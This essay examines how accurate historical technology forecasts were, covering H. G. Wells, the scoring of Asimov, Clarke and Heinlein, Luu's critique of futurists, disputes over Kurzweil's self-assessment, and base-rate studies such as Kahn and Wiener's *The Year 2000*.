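| London, Berlin and St Petersburg will pass 20 million people, and New York, Philadelphia, Chicago and Hankow (now part of Wuhan) will reach about 40 million | None has within ordinary city boundaries, though London has if it includes everyone within 100 miles, as Wells thought it might |
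| Moving platforms will carry people around cities at up to 28 miles an hour | Slow ones carry people around airports |
| Hidden riflemen in trenches will stop any open attack and bring about a deadlock | Right for 1914–18, though millions of conscripts did the fighting and not the few thousand picked marksmen he imagined |
| A war at sea between two naval powers will last a week or so, and captains will try to ram | Wrong in both world wars |
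| Engineers and scientists will take power, and democracy will pass away | Not so far |

Wells thought that a successful aeroplane would fly "very probably before 1950". The Wright brothers flew in 1903, so the forecast is true as written, but in a later preface to *The World Set Free* (1914) he called himself "rather a slow prophet" and admitted that the war aeroplane had arrived about twenty years ahead of his forecast. He was right that an army with command of the air would see everything while its enemy fought blind, and that it would drop explosives far behind the front, but he pictured the aircraft as a row of gas bags with a steel ram. He also thought flying would probably never seriously change transport, because people get giddy and have to come down to earth to live.

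Wells was badly wrong about submarines. He wrote that his imagination "refuses to see any sort of submarine doing anything but suffocate its crew" and sink. He thought they could play a small part in harbours and narrow waters, but that people greatly exaggerated the threat to merchant shipping. In September 1914 a single German submarine sank three British cruisers in under two hours, and by the spring of 1917 submarines were sinking so many merchant ships that British leaders feared losing the war.

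People often credit Wells with foreseeing the tank in his 1903 short story "The Land Ironclads". Two years earlier, in a footnote to *Anticipations*, he had written that reason inclined him to expect such machines, but that he could picture only "iron tortoises gallantly rushed by hidden men". Anyone who cites the story but omits the footnote is selecting on the outcome within one man's work. Wells himself wrote that the misses in *The World Set Free*, the novel his admirers cite for its atomic bombs, far outnumbered its hits.

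In 2007, Paul Crabtree, a retired American government analyst, scored dozens of predictions from *Anticipations*. According to The Wilson Quarterly, he found about 80 percent at least partly right and 60 percent "extremely accurate", with the worst failures on religion and women's work. These figures depend heavily on what counts as one prediction. The spread of cities could count as one hit, or as one hit and seven misses if the wrong population forecasts are counted separately. The few pages on naval war could count as one miss, or as at least four if submarines, raids on shipping, ramming and the length of the war are scored separately.

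### Three science fiction writers

*Anticipations* helped make Wells famous as a prophet, so his record does not meet Cowen's demand for thinkers who were not picked for their successes. Karnofsky tried to meet it with Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He vaguely remembered a "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for the phrase and took the names that came up. To check that the writers were relevant, he also searched briefly for their predictions and found a couple of articles with a few good and bad examples but no systematic count.

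Choosing these three writers doesn't fully avoid survivorship bias. A writer whose imagined future soon looks ridiculous may lose readers, so some foresight could have helped them stay famous. Arb Research, the consultancy that did the counting for Karnofsky, reduced the problem by ignoring their fiction. It collected 475 digital files of their books, essays and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction, and searched them by computer and by hand for forecasts related to technology. Contractors helped score each forecast as right, wrong or ambiguous, with near misses counted as ambiguous.

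Most of the forecasts had no clear date. Arb generally gave these the average time horizon of the same author's dated forecasts, and Karnofsky then counted every forecast with a horizon of at least 30 years. An undated forecast of cities in space could therefore be marked wrong for missing a deadline that its author never set.

Arb also rated how difficult each forecast had been when the author made it:

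1. already generally known
2. the consensus of experts
3. speculative, but in line with a trend
4. ahead of the trend, or oddly detailed
5. prescient, with no trend to go on

Karnofsky called a forecast difficult if it scored 4 or 5. He also separated forecasts about what technology would be able to do from those about its effects on the economy or culture. The table gives the share of forecasts that came true, excluding ambiguous ones. The last column covers the forecasts left after subtracting those about technical capability from the total.

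| Writer | All forecasts | Difficult forecasts | What technology could do | Economic and cultural effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

Asimov's best forecasts are impressive. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition, and that phones would have screens on which people could study documents and read passages from books. But in the same article he also predicted vehicles that would travel a foot or two above the ground, and a 2014 World's Fair, which never took place, that would show ballet on three-dimensional television inside a revolving cube.

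Clarke did about as well overall, but Karnofsky found Clarke's hits less striking because many of them amounted to predicting that progress would be unexciting. Some of Heinlein's hits were obvious, such as the forecast that nobody would travel through time. He also predicted both that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold and, elsewhere, that they would have conquered it. Leech (2022) sums up the three writers in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance report* by saying that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either."

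Luke Muehlhauser, who looked into old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, had the impression that past futurists were better at judging what would be feasible than when it would arrive or how it would change society. Arb's figures support his impression about society, since the three writers together were right on 51 percent of their forecasts about technical capability and 35 percent of those about economic and cultural effects. The figures can't be used to check his impression about timing, because a forecast that came true late counts as wrong. For example, Clarke claimed in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by 1983, but the first working rover landed there in 1997.

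The difficulty ratings look less reliable. People ought to do worse on difficult forecasts than on easy ones, but Asimov and Clarke were right on 24 of their 45 difficult forecasts (53 percent) and on 128 of the other 284 (45 percent). The gap is small enough to be chance. However, the scorers already knew what had happened, and the top rating on their scale was "prescient", a word few people would use for a failed forecast. If they tended to rate hits as more difficult than misses, hindsight bias has made the two men look better on difficult forecasts than they were. Heinlein had only one hit in seventeen, so this bias can't have helped him much.

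Arb offered to pay readers for every score it changed because of their criticism, and it did change some. Scorers had marked Heinlein right for saying that a continent-wide radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, apparently because autopilots exist. A reader pointed out that no central computer flies the planes, and Arb agreed to call the forecast ambiguous. It also stopped counting a forecast by Asimov about cities in space because the passage gave no definite date. Clarke had said in 1964 that people would one day be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth and conduct their business from Tahiti or Bali. Arb lowered its difficulty rating for this forecast from 4 to 3, but Karnofsky, who was impressed by the forecast, disagreed. Single changes like these hardly affect Clarke's record of 277 forecasts, but they matter a great deal to Heinlein's record of seventeen.

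In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer partially checked the scoring by having OpenAI language models find and score the forecasts in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Arb had found 14 forecasts there, and the models found 15. Ten matched, and seven of those got the same score from both. The models were generally harsher than Arb, and Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the models closer to Arb, so the agreement is a little weaker than it sounds.

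### The futurists on Wikipedia's list

Dan Luu, a programmer, did a similar exercise in 2022 and reached a much more negative conclusion. He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, leaving out people whose predictions he could not easily find or who had predicted only the distant future. He scored the predictions himself.

The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent of his predictions right in roughly the first half of *Visions*, his 1997 book about the coming century. Patrick Dixon, a business speaker, scored highest, with 10 percent for *Futurewise* (1998), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7 percent. Luu found too few checkable forecasts by the architect Buckminster Fuller, the designer Jacque Fresco or the physicist Gerard O'Neill to give them firm percentages, but hardly any of the ones he could check had come true. Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, who wrote two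 of the best-selling books about the future, were mostly too vague to score.

Luu also looked at how these people reasoned. Dixon noticed that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. Kaku thought the microprocessor would be obsolete by 2020, partly because he put great weight on technologies he considered "quantum". O'Neill expected many space colonies by about 2010. Toffler often predicted that a trend would continue just before it stopped. Luu thought they mostly applied one or two big ideas to subjects they knew superficially, and seldom studied their mistakes.

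If futurists become famous for correct forecasts, futurists in general have probably done even worse than these scores suggest. But they may instead become famous for being bold or entertaining, in which case the futurists on the list could be no more accurate than average, or even less accurate. The scores also depend on one person's reading of what each forecast meant.

Luu found no good forecasters on the list, so he picked some from memory for comparison, which he acknowledged could introduce several biases. In 2004, the software engineer Steve Yegge made nine checkable predictions about his industry, mostly for the next five to ten years, and Luu scored him at 50 percent. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets. Luu couldn't score the predictions in 1990s memos by Microsoft executives because the predictions had no dates, but he thought the memos' picture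 of the internet's future was uncannily accurate.

Luu's comparison is weak evidence for his plausible conclusion that good forecasters know their subject deeply and learn from their errors. A programmer who tries to remember accurate forecasters will tend to think of people who knew a lot about computers, whether or not such people usually forecast well. To test the idea, Luu would also have needed to include the software engineers and executives who knew just as much and were wrong. He mentions one, Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who said that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market. The comparison is also uneven because Yegge was looking a few years ahead, while many of the futurists were looking decades ahead.

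Luu had a better answer to the suspicion that Yegge was merely lucky: Yegge continued to be accurate after Luu first noticed him. Earlier luck could explain why Luu noticed him, but not why he was accurate afterwards.

### Why Karnofsky says "fine" and Luu says "bad"

Karnofsky called the three writers' record "fine". Luu thought Karnofsky had reached this verdict by repeatedly rounding up towards the conclusion he wanted.

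Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly about near misses. Karnofsky excluded them, along with ambiguous forecasts, whereas Luu argued that a near miss is still a miss. Arb put near misses and ambiguous forecasts in one category. If that whole category counts as wrong, which is the harshest possible reading, Asimov's score falls from 44 to 35 percent, Clarke's from 47 to 40 and Heinlein's from 32 to 28. These scores are still about three to four times Dixon's 10 percent, and Luu accepted that the science fiction writers had done significantly better than the futurists he assessed.

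Luu objected more strongly to what Arb had counted as a forecast. Arb gave Asimov a hit for saying that people "may well" use computers to the full to foster creativity, a statement that no outcome could have proved false. It gave him another for saying that the consequences of waste and pollution would become more apparent, when they were already doing so. Luu would have left both out of the count. Excluding such items throughout would probably lower all three writers' scores, but nobody has published a count that does so.

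Neither man compared the forecasters with a baseline, meaning a simple rival method. Without one, a hit rate of 45 percent could be excellent or poor. Suppose two people each make 100 forecasts and get 45 right. If informed people at the time would have given each of the first person's forecasts a 10 percent chance, they would have expected about 10 hits, so the first forecaster knew something that others did not. If they would have given each of the second person's forecasts a 70 percent chance, they would have expected about 70 hits, and the second forecaster would have done better by accepting the common view. A coin toss is a poor baseline because few forecasts are as likely to be true as false before anyone looks into them. "Nobody will travel through time" is nearly certain, while a life-size ballet in a revolving cube at a particular fair requires several unlikely things to happen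 together.

Caplan's perfect record is an extreme case. Luu explains that Caplan waits for other people to say something rash and then bets against it. This is a sensible way to win bets, but it will hardly ever reveal a great change before it becomes likely. A forecaster with a much lower score could be far more useful to someone who wants to know what such a change might be.

Karnofsky admitted that he had no clear benchmark and relied on his own sense of how hard the forecasts were. He was struck that anyone could get nearly half right when looking so far ahead in so much detail, and he noted that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* had also scored about 45 percent. Luu replied that forecasters deserve credit for difficulty only when their difficult forecasts come true. Someone who is right only about the safe predictions has shown no talent for bold ones. This describes Heinlein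 well, but not Asimov or Clarke, unless hindsight badly distorted the difficulty ratings.

Luu and Karnofsky also had different reasons for asking. Luu wanted to know which methods produce accurate forecasts, and a method that fails nine times in ten is a bad one. Karnofsky wanted to know whether arguments about the distant future deserve any attention, and a much lower hit rate can be enough to justify that. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of damage if a forecast came true. It is worth buying if the forecast has more than a 5 percent chance of coming true. If each forecaster's hit rate were a fair guide to his next forecast, the precaution would be worth buying for a forecast by Dixon, whose hit rate was 10 percent, but not for one by Kaku, whose hit rate was 3 percent. Someone planning a career or a factory around a forecast would need much better odds.

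This reasoning helps Karnofsky, but it depends on details that the hit rates leave out. The precaution has to work, and the forecast has to be as likely to come true as the forecaster's others. Warnings of catastrophe may come true less often than remarks about telephones. There are also a great many high-stakes forecasts. A person who bought the precaution for every forecast by someone with Kaku's record would pay about $33 million for each $20 million of damage prevented.

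Karnofsky thought that forecasts about advanced AI were probably more reliable than the three science fiction writers' predictions. The writers gave no probabilities and little reasoning, whereas the work he relied on included surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, reports that had taken thousands of hours, and training in how to state confidence accurately. Luu was not persuaded that such effort would help if the result still rested on a guess. In one of the reports, the probability of transformative AI ranged from 34 to 88 percent depending on how much cheaper computing became after 2025, and Luu saw no good support for the figure the report used. The three writers' records don't show whether Karnofsky or Luu is right, because by Karnofsky's account none of the three had tried the methods he was defending.

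## When does a vague forecast count as a hit?

Luu gives Ray Kurzweil's forecasts a score of 7 percent, Kurzweil gives them 86 percent, and volunteers who scored them came out in between. The scorers did not all use the same list of forecasts, which explains part of the gap. But many of the forecasts are also vague enough that two people who agree about what happened can disagree about whether Kurzweil was right. This lets an admirer count a miss as a hit once the outcome is known.

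### Kurzweil's 86 percent and Luu's 7 percent

Kurzweil described life in 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he divided that description into 147 predictions and judged them himself. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent of the total. Earlier, in January 2010, he had told a critic that the book contained 108 predictions, of which 102, or 94 percent, were correct or essentially correct, according to John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) in IEEE Spectrum.

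Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked other people to do the scoring. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the same material into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, the figures were 30 and 57 percent. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2019. Karnofsky reports that 52 percent of those ratings were plainly false, and that ratings of false or weakly false outnumbered ratings of true or weakly true by almost three to one.

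Luu used a different list. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86 percent figure in an article and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu scored that list as it stood when Diamandis cited it and found 4 hits among 59 forecasts. Counting as hits three borderline cases that Luu had left out would bring the total to 7 out of 62, or 11 percent.

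| Scorer | What they scored | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 forecasts for 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct | 2% wrong, 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% of ratings | 46% of ratings |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | The same statements, except one | 30% of ratings | 57% of ratings |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 statements about 2019 | About a quarter of ratings | About two-thirds of ratings |
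| Luu, 2022 | 59 forecasts for years from 1985 to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

Luu's 7 percent does not directly refute Kurzweil's 86 percent, because Kurzweil was scoring ten-year forecasts from one book, while many of the forecasts on Luu's list were for 2019. Armstrong's volunteers also thought Kurzweil had done much worse on those. In the rows for 2009, which are easier to compare, Kurzweil's score for himself is at least twice what either group of volunteers gave him. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged his forecasts surprisingly good and his own assessment of them very inaccurate.

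Luu also objects that Armstrong's percentages are shares of ratings, which people often mistake for shares of forecasts. If ten people rate ten statements, and every statement gets one "true" and nine "false", then ten percent of the ratings are "true" even though most raters judged every statement false. In the 2020 data, 12 percent of the ratings were "true", but only 3 of the 105 statements came out as true when Luu averaged the ratings for each one.

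He is right about the distinction, but averaging biases results toward the middle of the scale. If 80 percent of raters call a statement true (1 on the scale) and 20 percent call it false (5), the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Similarly, 52 percent of the ratings were "false", but only 32 of the 105 statements (30 percent) averaged out as false. Luu's 3 percent is therefore no better a measure of the hit rate than Armstrong's 12 percent.

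### One forecast, several verdicts

Kurzweil's forecast for 2009 was that "cables are disappearing" and that printers, displays and pointing devices would communicate without wires. He marked this correct, pointing out that he had not claimed the cables would already be gone. Luu marked it wrong because even in 2022 cables had not come close to disappearing. Armstrong, in a trial scoring of ten randomly chosen forecasts, called it weakly true because wireless parts had spread, though his own desk was full of cables. All three knew that some devices had lost their cables and most had not. They disagreed about whether "disappearing" means becoming less common or almost gone. If it means becoming less common, a slow rise in sales of wireless mice would have been enough, and it is hard to see how the forecast could have failed.

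Kurzweil predicted that people would use computer displays built into eyeglasses, with a tiny laser projecting images onto the retina. He did not say that the displays would be common, so whether he was right depends on what counts as "used". He marked the forecast correct because a few companies made wearable displays and some American soldiers had them. Luu answered that pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so a few specialised users cannot make the forecast a success.

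Rennie raised the same objection to a talk that Kurzweil gave in February 2005. Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010 because they would be small enough to build into clothing and the surroundings. If smartphones count as computers disappearing, the forecast was already true when he made it, because the BlackBerry phone had been on sale since 2002. A forecast should not count as a hit under an interpretation that made it true from the start.

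Kurzweil also expected people to have "at least a dozen computers" on and around their bodies, linked in a small network. He rated this essentially correct, arguing that someone at a desk might have a phone, a camera, a music player, a laptop and a printer, and that a modern chip contains several processors, each of which he was willing to count as a computer. Rennie asked how many of these devices were networked in any sense. Kling (2017), in *Reality vs. Kurzweil’s expectations*, thought the forecast looked wrong, but that the smartphone had taken over the jobs Kurzweil expected the dozen computers to do, in some cases after 2009. This seems the most useful verdict because, unlike a single mark of right or wrong, it separates what Kurzweil foresaw (the jobs) from what he got wrong (the number of machines and, partly, the date).

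Sometimes a clear forecast gets a vague verdict. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer. In his review he admitted that they did not, but he rated the forecast "partially correct" because good dictation apps had just come out. In 2017, the prospect still seemed remote to Kling.

Kurzweil had some grounds for complaint about his critics. One had listed three of his hits and five of his supposed misses but left out well over a hundred other forecasts, which is selection on the outcome with the opposite aim. A commenter on Armstrong's results also suggested that volunteers might have marked some forecasts as wrong because they did not know how far the newest products had spread, and proposed showing them Kurzweil's evidence to see how many would change their minds. That would be a good experiment for disputes about facts, but it would not settle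 whether three-dimensional chips were "commonly used" in 2009. Kurzweil and Rennie both cited a market forecast that such chips would still have only about 6 percent of most of the semiconductor market in 2015, yet Kurzweil marked his prediction correct and Rennie called the chips a niche product.

### Late forecasts and divided ones

Most of the forecasts that Kurzweil called "essentially correct" had not yet come true. He expected them to within a year or two, and argued that this was close enough because he had made his forecasts by decade. For example, he had forecast that supercomputers would perform 20 million billion calculations per second by 2009. At the end of 2010 the fastest machine ran at about an eighth of that speed, but IBM was building one that would reach it in 2012.

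A forecast that is three years late can still be valuable, and critics who had expected a delay of decades were further from the truth than Kurzweil was. But Kurzweil told Fortune (2017) that other futurists lacked a good method for predicting when things will happen, and that 78 percent of his own forecasts for 2009 had been correct "exactly to the year". That figure is the share he judged true by the end of 2009, including some that had been true for a decade. For example, he had predicted that people would combine idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers, and he wrote in his review that they had been doing this since the late 1990s. If he claims accuracy to the year, he cannot fairly excuse a late forecast by saying that its date meant the whole decade.

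The number of forecasts also depends on how they are counted. Kurzweil counted 108 and then 147, and Armstrong counted 172. In one passage, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list split this into two statements, and one of the volunteers marked the first false and the second true. The passage scored 50 percent even though its only surprising claim was wrong. Dividing a passage can also lower the forecaster's score, because a single mistake about intelligent roads counts as four misses if three further statements depend on those roads.

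### The forecasts of 1964

Some forecasts are too vague for anyone to score. Muehlhauser (2019) lists several examples in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, including a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The prediction doesn't define "reliable." In a town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who predicts a dry day every morning will be right 90 percent of the time, but those forecasts wouldn't be useful to anyone. A scorable version of the 1964 prediction would need to name a place, a quantity such as the next day's rainfall, and the expected accuracy.

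Another forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in operation between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the growth of the internet could make this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Other forecasts from that year were of "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, and of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The first could mean one vaccine against all these diseases or many vaccines given to everyone. The chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 might or might not satisfy the second, since it could only play chess.

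He contrasts these with forecasts that a judge can check:

| Year of forecast | Forecast for 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air | About 370 |
| 1980 | A world population of 6.35 billion | About 6.1 billion |
| 1977 | American cars will average 27 to 29 miles per gallon | About 28 for new cars, but about 22 for all cars on the road |

The first two forecasts were misses if the exact figure had to be right, but a reader can see that they were close and decide whether that is close enough. Nobody can say whether the weather forecast missed, or by how much. Numbers do not remove every ambiguity, however. The third forecast included a range, a unit and a year, but whether it was right still depends on which cars it referred to.

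### Reading the outcome back into the words

Some people credit Buckminster Fuller with foreseeing Bitcoin, the digital currency that appeared in 2009, because in an interview he predicted a realistic system of accounting for wealth. Luu went back to the interview and found a different argument. Fuller said that wealth is really energy and that nobody can destroy energy, so wealth can only grow, which would make the whole world successful. Bitcoin resembles this only in that computers use a great deal of energy to create bitcoins. Owners lose bitcoins for good when they lose their passwords, and the price often falls sharply.

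Someone who heard Fuller's forecast about wealth at the time could not have used it to predict anything like Bitcoin. An oil-backed currency, electricity credits or an energy tax would have fitted his words better. In the same interview he predicted that people would travel by radio, because atoms and radio waves both have frequencies. Admirers who remember only the remark about wealth have selected it because of what happened later, and have also read most of its meaning into it.

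Reading a forecast in context can also count against the forecaster. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years: "It's breathing down our necks." Arb marked this wrong, and a reader of Karnofsky's article objected. The first satellite flew in 1957 and the first person in 1961, so on a plain reading Heinlein was right. Arb's data collector replied that Heinlein had meant travel for ordinary people, because the lines just before it are about a frail aunt who retires to the Moon. The reader checked the essay and agreed that the context suggested this, though Heinlein could still say that he had literally predicted space travel of any kind.

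In a second forecast from the same essay, Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, "C.O.D." (cash on delivery), and that "it's yours when you pay for it". Arb's collector took this to mean cheap commercial flights. The reader took it to mean that governments could have the technology as soon as they were willing to fund it. They did not settle the disagreement. Heinlein's 1965 comment that "we are paying for it and the cost is high" supports the reader's interpretation. Even so, the forecast isn't clearly a hit, because no person has yet travelled to another planet despite government spending.

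### Historians on precursors

Historians of science know this problem from disputes over who had an idea first. The sociologist Robert Merton called the determined search for old passages that seem to foreshadow a later discovery "adumbrationism". In a 1967 essay, he distinguished three degrees of resemblance that are confused in such searches. Two scientists may make the same discovery independently. An earlier writer may *anticipate* a discovery by stating part of it without drawing the same consequences, or may only *adumbrate* it, with a vague likeness and almost none of the consequences worked out.

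On Merton's scale, Landau's 1934 remark about neutron reactions is an anticipation of atomic energy. Szilard went further by working out a critical thickness. Wells's bombs are only an adumbration, or vague foreshadowing, of the real ones. Fuller's remark about wealth hardly counts even as an adumbration.

Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher and historian of science, argued in a 1966 lecture that it is a mistake to call someone a precursor, because doing so moves a thinker from one framework of ideas into another, where his words mean something different. He wrote that one should make sure two stretches of road belong to the same road before joining them end to end. When Soddy wrote in 1909 about breaking up uranium at will, he meant making it release its radioactive energy on demand. A modern reader who takes this to mean fission is adding an idea that nobody had for another thirty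 years.

But Canguilhem's standard is too strict for judging forecasts. Historians want to know what a writer understood, while people who rely on a forecast want to know whether it would have helped them. A government that took Wells's novel seriously in 1914 would have correctly expected bombs that could destroy cities, even though his physics was wrong. Armstrong gave his volunteers a rule of this kind, which he set out in a companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. A prediction has to be something that a person who believed it in 1999 could have used to improve their life. His example of one that fails is "Two mighty towers will fall". After September 2001 it seems to describe the attacks on New York, but beforehand it could equally have meant the decline of two institutions or a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*.

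### A test for a fair hit

A forecast deserves to count as a hit if it passes four checks:

1. The forecaster fixed the wording before the outcome, including what would count as "common" or "reliable".
2. The forecast has a date, and nobody moves it later.
3. The judge does not know who made the forecast.
4. Someone has worked out how many different outcomes would have satisfied it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a public list of forecasts that passes the first two tests. On 1 January 2018, he gave each forecast a date before which the event would not happen, a date by which it would, or both. He wrote "not in my lifetime" for events he did not expect before 2050. He reviews the list every year and marks the forecasts whose outcome is clear (Brooks, 2023). However, he judges his own forecasts, and it is usually easy to predict that something will *not* happen before next year.

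Hiding the forecaster's name matters because judges have loyalties. Luu distrusted Armstrong's ratings partly because many of the raters came from LessWrong, and he thought its members were poor judges of such questions. One commenter there suspected that raters would lean towards pessimism to avoid looking foolish. A judge who sees Kurzweil's forecasts mixed with other people's, without names, has less chance to favour either side. Another reader suggested scoring a psychic's book of dated technology forecasts from 1998 in the same way. If the psychic's forecasts did as well as Kurzweil's, Kurzweil's score would be no evidence of insight.

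The last check identifies forecasts that were likely to count as hits because they could be read in many ways. Suppose "two mighty towers will fall" has ten reasonable readings, each with a 10 percent chance of coming true within a decade. If the readings are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A forecaster who committed to one reading would have only a 10 percent chance, so a hit would be much more impressive.

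When nobody can list all the ways to read a forecast, judges can still test how vague it is. One group rates Kurzweil's statement that "cables are disappearing", and another rates the opposing statement that "cables are still the normal way to connect a computer". If 60 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second call their statement true, the total is 130 percent, when clear opposites should total about 100. The wording is then loose enough that most judges would have called Kurzweil right whichever statement he had written.

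Kurzweil has made at least one forecast to a much higher standard. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince human judges that it is a person. The two men put up $20,000 and negotiated detailed rules for the test. In his 2010 review, Kurzweil accepted that Kapor would win the money if a computer first passed in 2033, but said his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct".

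## What share of old technology forecasts came true?

To find a base rate for technology forecasts, researchers have to score whole collections, so that forgotten forecasts count as much as famous ones. They have done this several times since the 1970s and found hit rates from 14 to 76 percent. Much of the difference comes from what they counted as a hit.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

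In 1967, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book listed 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge the whole list, and fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time.

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight judges with experience in industry and universities separately rated each forecast. The scale had five ratings: 1 for a remarkable forecast that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for one that had not happened yet, 4 for one that was wrong, and 5 for one that made the judges wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as a hit if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45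 percent were hits.

This rule mixes up whether an innovation arrived with how impressive the forecast was. If six judges gave a forecast 2 and the other two gave it 3, the average was 2.25 and the forecast counted as a miss, although three-quarters of the panel thought it had come true. If four judges gave 1 and four gave 3, it counted as a hit, although half the panel thought it had not come true. So 45 percent is only a rough estimate of the share of the innovations that arrived.

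The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts straight to homes, and many uses for lasers. They gave their worst ratings to two forecasts of human hibernation (one for hours or days, the other for months or years), nuclear explosives for mining and similar work, and cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

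Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication were right, while no other field did better than about 50 percent. He attributes the difference to a trend that anyone could see in 1967, when the equipment was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable. Kahn and Wiener therefore needed less foresight in this field than in the others.

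Muehlhauser argues that they implied very high probabilities for the innovations, though they did not state one for each. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. On the plainest reading, they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true, twice as many as did. They may have meant only that 90 or more of the innovations each had a great likelihood, which Muehlhauser takes to be about 65 to 90 percent. In that case they should still have expected at least 58 to come true.

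Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If everything on this second list was less likely than everything on the first, they must have put each of the hundred above 83 percent. This is a good argument, although Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks they meant this to cover their broad scenarios and not the list.

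Karnofsky concludes, more mildly, that people often get 40 to 50 percent of interesting forecasts right but sound too sure of them. But a research planner who trusted the confidence expressed in the 1967 forecasts would have paid for a lot of work on hibernation.

### Whether and when

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) examined predictions made by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were in the process of coming true. This is a generous standard because it counts predictions that had not yet fully come true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. These findings are a problem for anyone who counts Szilard only among careful experts and assumes that such experts have a high success rate. However, Wise did not compare good arguments with bad ones,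 and some experts argue badly. He also found that people who predicted no change were as accurate as people who predicted change. Predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, a gap that Arb also found in the records of the three science fiction writers.

Later researchers were stricter about dates. In a study funded by the US Defense Department, a consultancy then called the Tauri Group checked about 300 technology forecasts. It counted a forecast as correct if the predicted year was off by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the event happened in 1995 or never happened, the forecast was wrong.

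Under this rule, 38 to 39 percent of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead were hits, compared with 14 percent of those for 11 years or more. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which summarizes these figures, adds that the consultancy had removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports that only two of the nine features it recorded, the forecast's time horizon and its method, made a significant difference. Forecasters who used numbers best predicted when something would happen, while experts giving their opinion best predicted whether it would.

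The group then enlarged the collection to 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, and analysts managed to check 1,055 of the forecasts. These figures come from New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), which reviews the old results and adds no new forecasts. Short-term forecasts and forecasts of numerical trends again did best.

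Open Philanthropy later had the same consultancy, by then renamed, look only at forecasts for ten years ahead or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. The reports covered technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. Her team could check 435 of the forecasts, and 152 of those (35 percent) were hits under the same 30 percent rule. Among technology forecasts, 47 of 128 (37 percent) were hits. Economic forecasts did worst, at 18 percent.

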